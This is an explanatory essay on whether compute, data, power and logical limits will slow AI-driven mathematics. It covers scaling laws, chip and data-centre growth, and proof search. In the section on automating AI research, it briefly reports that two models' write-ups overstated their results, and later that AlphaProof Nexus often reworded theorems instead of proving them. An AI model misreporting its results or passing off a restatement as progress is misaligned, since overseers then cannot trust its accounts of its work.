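AI mathematics could in principle reduce some of its own computing costs. Language models spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method, and that no method can achieve a lower exponent than 2.25. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

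At n = 10,000 the formulas differ by a factor of 1,000, but they leave out the constant in front. If the new method does 1,000 times as much work per unit of its formula, the saving disappears at that size. If it does a million times as much, it does less work overall only when n exceeds 100 million, and a single matrix of that size would fill 10,000 terabytes at one byte per entry. The methods that held earlier records for the exponent had constants so large that nobody uses them. Chips also use much of their time and energy moving numbers, which a count of operations leaves out. The other half of the proof sets a real but distant limit, since it rules out any method with an exponent below 2.25.

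Smaller improvements have had measurable effects. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and keep the versions that score best. It made a matrix routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%, and a scheduling rule it found recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. These savings are worth large sums to Google but are tiny compared with the price trend, since it takes about 255 separate savings of 1% to make something 13 times cheaper.

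A bigger gain would come from AI that invents better training methods. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which asked models to devise a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully match it.

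More money might not have helped. In a similar test, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

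Anthropic's figures look very different. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* adds that AI led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so it calls for some caution. But both sets of findings can be right, because most research work consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and an agent can lead a lot of that without having an original idea.

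OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, the work that would most directly cut the price of inference. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

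The measured price trends already include whatever AI research has saved so far, so adding those savings to the 13-fold rate would count them twice. A strong feedback loop should make prices fall faster, but Zhu's index went flat in the first seven months of 2026, while Claude's share of Anthropic's research was rising. This is weak evidence against a loop, because a company short of computing power can keep its savings as profit or spend them on a larger model instead of lowering its list prices.

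## How long can the computing behind AI keep growing?

Effective compute keeps rising partly because efficiency improves and partly because AI companies buy many more chips every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Further growth would be pointless if extra computing no longer made models better. It would slow if companies ran short of money, chips, electricity or text, or if data centres took too long to build.

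### What training compute buys

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model works through trillions of tokens of text and learns to predict each one from those before it. Its error is small when it gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. The scaling law from Lu's calculation describes how this error falls, and it has the form

error = floor + A × C^(−κ)

where C is the training compute, and A and κ are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. The floor is there because no model can predict text perfectly, however large it is.

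Suppose a model has an error of 2.0, the floor is 1.2, and κ is 0.063, the value in Lu's illustration. Ten times as much computing multiplies the part above the floor, 0.8, by 10^(−0.063), or 0.865, so the error falls to 1.89. Another tenfold step brings it to 1.80, and a third to 1.72. The third step uses 100 times as much additional computing as the first and reduces the error by less.

In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) used a curve of this kind to estimate how performance rises with spending. OpenAI had measured how often models of different sizes wrote a correct program, and Lohn assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. On that basis, a $10 million model succeeds 64% of the time and a $100 million model 74%. Extending the curve gives about 80% for $1 billion and 91% for $1 trillion. But developers had already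 reached 94.4% on the same test by adapting GPT-4 for programming, which is higher than the curve's estimate for a $1 trillion model.

AI companies' own charts can hide how steep these costs are. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show accuracy rising smoothly with computing, but Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the computing axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the cost.

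A smooth fall in error can still produce a sudden jump in ability. Lohn's example is multiplication, where a model writes the answer one digit at a time and gets no credit unless every digit is right. Similarly, if a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole proof is right 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it is right 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. Anyone who tested only whole proofs would see the ability appear quite suddenly.

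Lean reduces this effect by rejecting bad steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with three independent tries per step, will finish a 100-step proof about 99% of the time. Real tries are not independent, and choosing the steps is often harder than carrying them out. Even so, a modest gain in training could move a whole class of theorems from out of reach to routine, and the error curve would not show which class or when.

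### A wall near 95%

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues that the gains from training ever larger models are nearly exhausted. Shukla plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against training compute and fits an S-curve that levels off near 95%. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 operations, about 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla summarizes the returns on this last stretch as 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase.

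As with PutnamBench, any test with a maximum score will produce a curve like this, whatever happens to the model's ability. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing doubles the odds that a model answers a question correctly. A model that starts at 50% then scores 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The gain per step shrinks from 17 points to 3, although the odds double every time.

The highest possible score may also be below 100%. If the official answers to 5% of the questions are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. Such errors can be common in hard tests, as Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports for one mathematics benchmark.

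Shukla's fit uses a curve with a built-in ceiling, and Shukla set the ceiling's position using only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The other curve families that Shukla tried also level off. The fit's exponent of 0.34 comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, where it describes the effect of a model's size. Extra computing is best divided between a larger model and more text, and the same paper's figures give an exponent for computing of only about 0.15. Using 0.34 makes the curve reach its ceiling too soon.

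Companies had also passed the supposed wall before Shukla described it. The curve reaches 95% at about 5.6 × 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about nine times as many to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

Single tests have ceilings, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best models' scores on this index have risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Because computing grows fivefold a year, these steady gains still mean diminishing returns per unit of computing, but the data show no limit so far.

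Shukla's narrower claim, that size alone gives poor returns, has held up better. GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed many users in early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, and OpenAI used far less. Shukla expected progress to come instead from training after pretraining, longer thinking and better design. Most gains in mathematics since then have come from those sources.

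### Learning by trial and error

Much of that later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This needs an automatic check, so it suits mathematics well. A program can compare a final number with the known answer, or run a whole proof through Lean, which needs no answer in advance. The problems must also be the right difficulty, because if the model fails every attempt, there is nothing to reinforce.

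Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning uses computing very inefficiently and works mostly by enabling a model to think for longer. His evidence is the o1 charts for a contest-mathematics test, where 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take about 10,000 times as much. The training did improve answers of a fixed length, but the larger gain came from enabling the model to use chains of thought about 30 times longer.

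At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning at little extra cost because they had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and its successor o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT models would now take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could afford. Further gains would have to come from longer inference, which users pay for every time they run the model.

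Inference costs are less of a problem for mathematics than for most uses of AI. A company that runs a chatbot pays for longer thinking on every question it answers, but a theorem needs only one proof, so a lab can pay for a very long run once.

The essay *Slowdown After 2028*, posted on a forum for AI researchers in 2025, raises the more serious doubt that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model has already learned from text. In one experiment it cites, models with reinforcement learning did better than those without it when given only a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. The switch came somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If that held in general, pretraining would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve.

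This limit is hard to reconcile with the results of 2026, when models settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A direct test would be to give the same open problems to a version of the model from before its reinforcement learning and count how many attempts it needed. No such test seems to be public.

Ord's doubts about scale fit the recent data better, but they do not imply a stall. Faster growth in computing did not contribute to the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. However, Globaia adds that this speed-up falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

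### Growth rates that cannot all last

The table lists growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard and *AI scaling*. The last column shows how long each quantity would take to grow a thousandfold if its rate held.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 5.0 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 5.8 |
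| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 7.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 17 |

The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown faster than that of new chips, so the share of the world's new chips these runs use has doubled every year. If this continued, training runs that used 1% of a year's new chips would grow to need all of a year's new chips in under seven years. Growth in training compute must therefore eventually slow to the pace of chip production, even with unlimited money.

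OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of that year. The three labs' computing can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it, but their combined share can rise at most fivefold.

Companies have also been lengthening their training runs, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, a limit the leading models will reach around 2027 on current trends. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in computing would fall to about 3.6-fold unless companies used more chips to make up the difference.

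People have reported a slowdown too early before. Lohn noted in 2023 that the gaps between GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and found that a line with a kink fitted the training compute of the largest models better than a straight one. Growth was slower than in the 2010s, but it has continued at fivefold a year. Lohn's observation that many users prefer small models has held up better. The consultancy Omdia estimates that the number of parameters in the largest models has risen by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026).

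### Who pays for the next step

*Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of a leading AI training system at $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay describes as barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it describes as impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, computing grows only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which the essay puts at 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.55-fold while budgets rise. It estimates that computing will increase 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take until about 2050.

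Readers of the essay argued over how long this slow period would last. One suggested that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink once demand stopped rising. The author replied that lower margins could cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by only 2.8. The reader then estimated that more chips and better hardware would give growth of 1.56-fold a year, reducing the wait to about 17 years. At Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold, it would be 19 years. Another reader thought progress would not visibly slow until 2031 or 2032, because researchers need time to make full use of the computing they already have.

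The starting date is much less certain, because it depends on revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Most of the $80.7 billion loss is an accounting charge. The operating loss was $693 million, and the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic reportedly took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that pace the $140 billion system would cost about two years of its revenue. The commercial success that the essay called for looks much closer than it did in 2025.

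The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are in a less comfortable position. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine of these companies will spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to higher equipment prices, so the number of machines bought will grow less than spending.

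Other forecasters expect the growth in spending to fade soon. Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* reports that Goldman Sachs expects growth to fall from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. Goldman estimates that AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on applications for the cloud companies to earn strong returns. ICICI Bank's researchers expect spending by five American companies to stay close to $1.2 trillion from 2028 to 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). They also expect that spending to exceed the cash from the companies' operations in 2027, so lenders and shareholders would have to fund the difference.

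A funding crisis would probably slow AI faster than any technical limit, and investors are already nervous. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes a sharp fall in share prices over doubts about whether debt-funded data centres will pay off, and reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

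Even if companies spent the same amount on chips every year, the computing power of each year's new chips would still double about every 1.7 years, provided performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year. Forecasts of a levelling-off have also changed. TrendForce recently raised its estimate of growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

### Chips, electricity and building time

Chip output is still growing quickly, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. The computing power of chips sold per quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. Growth is also uneven. Broadcom, which works with Google to make Google's chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according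 to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Epoch AI also expects the 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity for running agents to slow. According to a Russian report on its data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 raised modelled capacity per chip 8-fold, but the next step, to the VR200, should raise it only about 2.2-fold. These figures are calculated maximums, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of its calculated throughput.

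Chip design also limits how large a model can usefully be. An online analysis, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that companies have enough computing power to train larger models than most current chips can run efficiently. It predicts that Google and Anthropic will make the next increase in model size in late 2026 or early 2027, once they have enough of Google's newer chips.

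Electricity is scarce in some parts of the United States but not in the country as a whole. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's average generation. That is also about half of France's average generation. If demand then doubled every year, it would reach 40% of American generation in 2030, so electricity supply could limit AI's growth within a few years even on the largest grids. Chips are becoming more efficient, which should slow the rise in demand.

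Shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and workers already delay data center projects. The Week's *Data centers* reports that New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a large Oracle project, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies may complete only half of their planned capacity in the near term. The largest site in operation, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, draws about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

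In 2025, Epoch AI made a more general argument based on construction time. It argued that as companies spend more on computing, they run into constraints that take longer to remove.

| Spending on computing | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
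| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The lead time for a computing cluster grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in spending. Epoch AI also assumes that investors, unsure whether a much larger system will pay off, prefer to build one stage and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Longer lead times slow each of these rounds. At the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's stock of computing, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

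The argument depends on investors waiting for results. If a company orders a new data centre every year without waiting, a two-year construction time delays the first one by two years but does not slow the growth that follows. Epoch AI acknowledges other ways round the problem, such as starting the permit process before funding arrives, and notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

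So far, companies have not waited much. Anthropic has committed at least $265.6 billion to cloud services and infrastructure through June 2030. OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the argument. On its dashboard, Epoch AI now describes the main trends as set to continue through 2030.

The construction times have proved about right. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, and the sites that Epoch AI tracks range from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth in the largest sites to return to the earlier trend, and Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

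Growth in computing could also stop by choice or by law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities.

### Running out of text

Training text could run short even sooner than chips. Many companies build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. This saves computing, but *Slowdown After 2028* points out that such models need far more text to make the best use of a training budget. When 1/32 of the network is active, the best ratio of text to active parameters is about six times as high as for an ordinary model.

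The essay estimates that a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations, possible in 2026, would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Developers of two open models disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Training on the same text five times works almost as well as training on five times as much new text, but that would supply only about 200 trillion. A run in 2028 with 12.5 times as much computing would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times. Research on repetition suggests that the last few rounds would add little.

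Readers pointed out that this research used datasets of under a trillion tokens, and that very large collections may already repeat the same ideas in different words. Training on the same text repeatedly might then stop helping sooner. Another reply was that more text keeps helping, slowly, because it contains more examples of rare things the model has not yet learned.

Mathematics is less exposed to this shortage than most subjects because models can make some of their own training material instead of relying only on what people have written. A model can propose a statement, try to prove or refute it, and learn from the attempts that Lean accepts. It is uncertain how much this helps on problems unlike the practice ones.

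### If training stalls and inference doesn't

All of these limits affect the training of better models first, because running an existing model doesn't require new text or a single enormous data centre. AI mathematics could keep advancing for years after training stalled, because labs could run the same models for longer and on more problems.

Existing chips leave a lot of room for longer runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, or 500 million for the long requests typical of agents, if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a strong open model. At the lower rate, they would have produced the 130 billion tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work in a little over four minutes, which is about 120,000 such runs a year. OpenAI's model probably uses more computing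 per token, but even if it used 100 times as much, the chips could complete about 1,200 such runs a year.

That capacity is also growing about 3.4-fold a year at a fixed model size. Under NOVA's cost law with α = 2, this growth would let a lab that kept its share of the chips make 1.8 times as many discoveries each year without any improvement in the model. The law covers only discoveries within the model's reach, and a stall in training would limit that reach. In many of its failed attempts, AlphaProof Nexus reworded the theorem instead of proving it, and with more computing it would probably just do the same again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that inference also has diminishing returns and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens.

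Better harnesses could delay that levelling-off, as the gap between h1 and simpler systems suggests, and so could cheaper inference. Lohn estimates that a model costing 100 times as much to train costs about 10 times as much to run. If companies stopped making models larger, they could use more of their efficiency gains for longer runs.

Competition from other users is a more immediate problem. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, though its measures of demand are crude. Signs of a shortage appeared in spring 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at busy times and that OpenAI began closing Sora, its video service, as demand for its coding agent grew rapidly.

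A shortage would raise the price of running the best models, and mathematicians would have to outbid software companies for them. The cost is still small for the labs themselves. The Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million at public prices, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if prices rose tenfold, a run of that size would cost less than 1% of a quarter's spending. University departments would find it much harder to pay.

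A stall in inference would do more damage, because it would also slow training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice problems, so a lab short of chips for inference can make fewer attempts at open problems and has fewer practice attempts to train on.

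## Are there limits in logic and proof search that more computing cannot remove?

The supply of computing grows a few-fold each year, but each extra idea a proof needs can multiply the number of possible proofs by ten. Suppose a proof needs k independent ideas, and the system picks each one from b plausible candidates but can check its picks only when the proof is finished. A blind search may then have to try all b^k combinations.

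| Ideas needed (k) | b = 10 | b = 3 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.5 billion | 1 million |
| 40 | 10^40 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.1 trillion |

If a proof needs 20 ideas, cutting the options to try for each idea from 10 to 3 makes the search about 29 billion times smaller. If the cost of computing keeps falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured on benchmarks, price cuts would take more than nine years to save as much. Better judgement about what to try therefore helps more than adding hardware. But the search still grows exponentially with the number of ideas, and even with 3 options for each, a proof of 40 ideas takes about 10^19 tries.

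Feedback on whether each pick was right would help even more, because finding 20 ideas with ten candidates each would then take at most 200 tries. Lean gives only part of this feedback, because it can show that a lemma is true but not that it leads towards the theorem. AlphaProof Nexus often got stuck this way, with one claim left to prove that merely restated the original problem.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

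Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who runs an automatic theorem proving group at Cambridge, has suggested a way to estimate how much searching a proof requires. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies OpenAI's May result and includes reflections by Gowers and his co-authors.

Gowers calls the measure "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Gowers applies this idea to proofs, replacing the program with a series of hints, written in bits, that lets an expert reconstruct the proof. An expert who lacks a hint of h bits can still try all 2^h possible hints, so Gowers estimates the difficulty as roughly 2^h + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hint. Choosing one of ten candidates takes about 3.3 bits, so 20 such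 choices need a hint of about 66 bits.

Gowers imagines a book of hints in which common advice has short codes. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, though it should take more here because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. The next step is to generalise Erdős's construction, a square grid of points. Treating the points as numbers of the form a + bi makes it natural to try the same construction in other number systems.

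Will Sawin suggested a further hint, to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping certain prime factors bounded in size. Sawin thought it would have helped an expert a great deal but probably would not have been enough for a proof. Gowers's impression is that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, since much of what the proof needed was already in the literature. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had earlier used several surprising ideas to solve a related Erdős problem about distances, and Gowers guesses that their proof would need a much longer series. He calls all of this wild speculation.

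Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains in the same collection why people missed the disproof. To find it, someone had to spend serious time on the conjecture, try to refute it although Erdős believed it, consider other number systems worth exploring, and know a specialised part of number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. An AI system can meet them all, and it loses little by following an unpromising path.

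A later experiment supports the idea that the hints were short. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the harness had produced a 22-page draft built around the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The team chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed, so the test was easier than the one OpenAI's model faced.

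### Why Gowers bet against a plateau

If AI could find only proofs with short hints, progress would slow once those ran out. In May, Gowers could see this limit lasting even two years only if, for some fundamental reason, AI explored the space of hints much less efficiently than people do. The model's published reasoning showed no obvious sign of this inefficiency, although each step might hide a lot of work. Gowers therefore bet that no plateau was near, and that AI would soon solve many problems that no one could dismiss as easier than expected.

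The bet depends on small models continuing to catch up with last year's large ones, because otherwise solving many problems might cost too much. Gowers pointed out that people struggle to find proofs with long hints too. Even if progress suddenly stalled, human mathematicians would have trouble competing with existing systems.

By August, Gowers had a more specific idea of what might slow AI down. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) noted that most of the famous AI results so far were examples or counterexamples. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) sorted the results of that period into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Gowers doubts that language models have a special talent for counterexamples. They can draw on a huge amount of mathematics and make many failed attempts, which suits some ways of finding examples, such as testing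 a stock of standard objects or choosing one at random.

Other ways of finding examples depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. A mathematician may start with an almost completely unspecified object, begin proving that it works, and add properties as the proof requires them. Or they may try to prove the opposite and study where the attempt fails. Gowers calls this skill of judgment "nose", and it amounts to keeping b small. In conversations about open problems, ChatGPT often told Gowers that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but not after five reductions with no visible progress.

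Gowers gives two reasons why more training might not produce this skill. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so they rarely show how an author chose between directions. Very fast search also reduces the pressure on a system to learn to search less, so its successes might rest on methods whose inefficiency is not yet obvious. In the table above, a system with b = 10 and a limit of 10 billion tries does as well as one with b = 3 and 59,049 tries on every proof of up to ten ideas. At 20 ideas, the system with b = 10 needs 10^20 tries.

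Gowers thinks it might help if training penalised dead ends as well as rewarding solutions. He expects language models to acquire the skill quite soon, and would accept a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as evidence that they had. The problem is to find the most points one can choose in a certain kind of finite space with no three in a line. The solution greatly improved on all earlier bounds using a method unlike anything Gowers had considered, and other mathematicians quickly put the method to use.

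### The bet against the results

Gowers's bet against a plateau proved right within months. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the full hypothesis was announced in November. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford never expected to see the October result in his lifetime and called the November one "several orders of magnitude more shocking."

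The Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss as a problem that turned out to be easy. It is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no single example could prove it. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize it partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

It is much less clear whether the proof passes Gowers's cap-set test. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, includes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes steering Claude towards a combination of two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, one of them already new and surprising. Claude then went well beyond that, for instance working out how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Under Gowers's measure, Alpöge's guidance was a good hint. A hint worth ten bits cuts a search by a factor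 of about a thousand, so the proof does not show what Claude could have found alone.

Gowers also wants a method that comes to seem natural and that others can use. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, but two weeks is too short to know whether they can.

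November's results in complexity theory, which studies how much work computations need, may be closer to what Gowers has in mind. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), many of that week's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional grids of numbers. A method that solves several problems in quick succession resembles the cap-set story more than a single enormous proof does.

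### What the theorems rule out

Good judgement can shorten the search for a proof only if a proof exists, and some true statements have no proof. The easiest way to show this starts with Turing's result about computer programs.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict, for any program, whether it eventually stops. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

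This carries over to proofs because a record of a program's steps, if the program stops, proves that it stops. A sound system of axioms, one that proves only true statements, therefore proves "this program stops" exactly when the program stops. A method for deciding which statements have proofs would also predict which programs stop, so it cannot exist either. Logicians call the problem undecidable.

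Incompleteness follows from the same fact. If a sound system could prove or refute every statement of the form "this program stops", a computer could predict which programs stop by listing all possible proofs in order of length until it reached the proof or the refutation. No computer can do this for every program. So for every sound system whose proofs a computer can check, there are programs that run forever although the system cannot prove that they do.

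Even when a proof exists, no computable function of the statement's length can limit how long the shortest proof must be. Suppose f(n) were such a limit, so that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A computer could then decide whether any statement is provable by calculating f(n) and checking every string up to that length. No method can decide this for all statements, so f cannot exist. For any computable function, such as 2^n or a tower of n twos, some provable statement of n symbols has only proofs longer than the function's value at n.

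Gödel added in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. For example, a system T can express a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in T of fewer than 10^100 symbols". If T had such a short proof, the sentence would be false. So if T is sound, the sentence is true and any proof of it in T has at least 10^100 symbols. T can prove it by checking every shorter string. A system that also assumes T is sound can prove it in a few lines, using the argument above. In general, no computable function limits how much a stronger system can shorten proofs, a result known as the speed-up theorem.

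The speed-up matters less in practice than it might seem, because mathematicians normally work in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than most theorems require. Good lemmas can also make proofs much shorter, without new axioms. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that rewriting a short proof without its lemmas can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials. A system that chooses good intermediate claims may therefore find proofs that direct search could not reach, though whether AI can invent deep concepts of its own is a separate question.

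### Finding short proofs

If we limit the search to proofs of at most n symbols, a computer can always determine whether a statement has one by trying every string. But with 100 possible symbols, there are about 100^n strings to try. Whether a much faster method exists is a version of the P versus NP problem.

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Searching for a proof of at most n symbols is in NP because a computer can check a proof quickly. It is also NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

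The puzzle called 3-SAT has n on/off switches and a list of rules, each naming up to three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches obeys a rule if at least one named switch is in its named position, and the goal is to find a setting that obeys every rule. If such a setting exists, writing it down and checking each rule gives a short proof that it exists. If none exists, a sound proof system has no proof that one does. A fast way to find short proofs would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and computer scientists have known since the early 1970s how to turn any problem in NP into one of these puzzles.

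P versus NP was still open in December 2026. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern an algebraic version of the question and do not settle the original. According to Root.cz, the leading complexity theorist Scott Aaronson responded to the November results by writing that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

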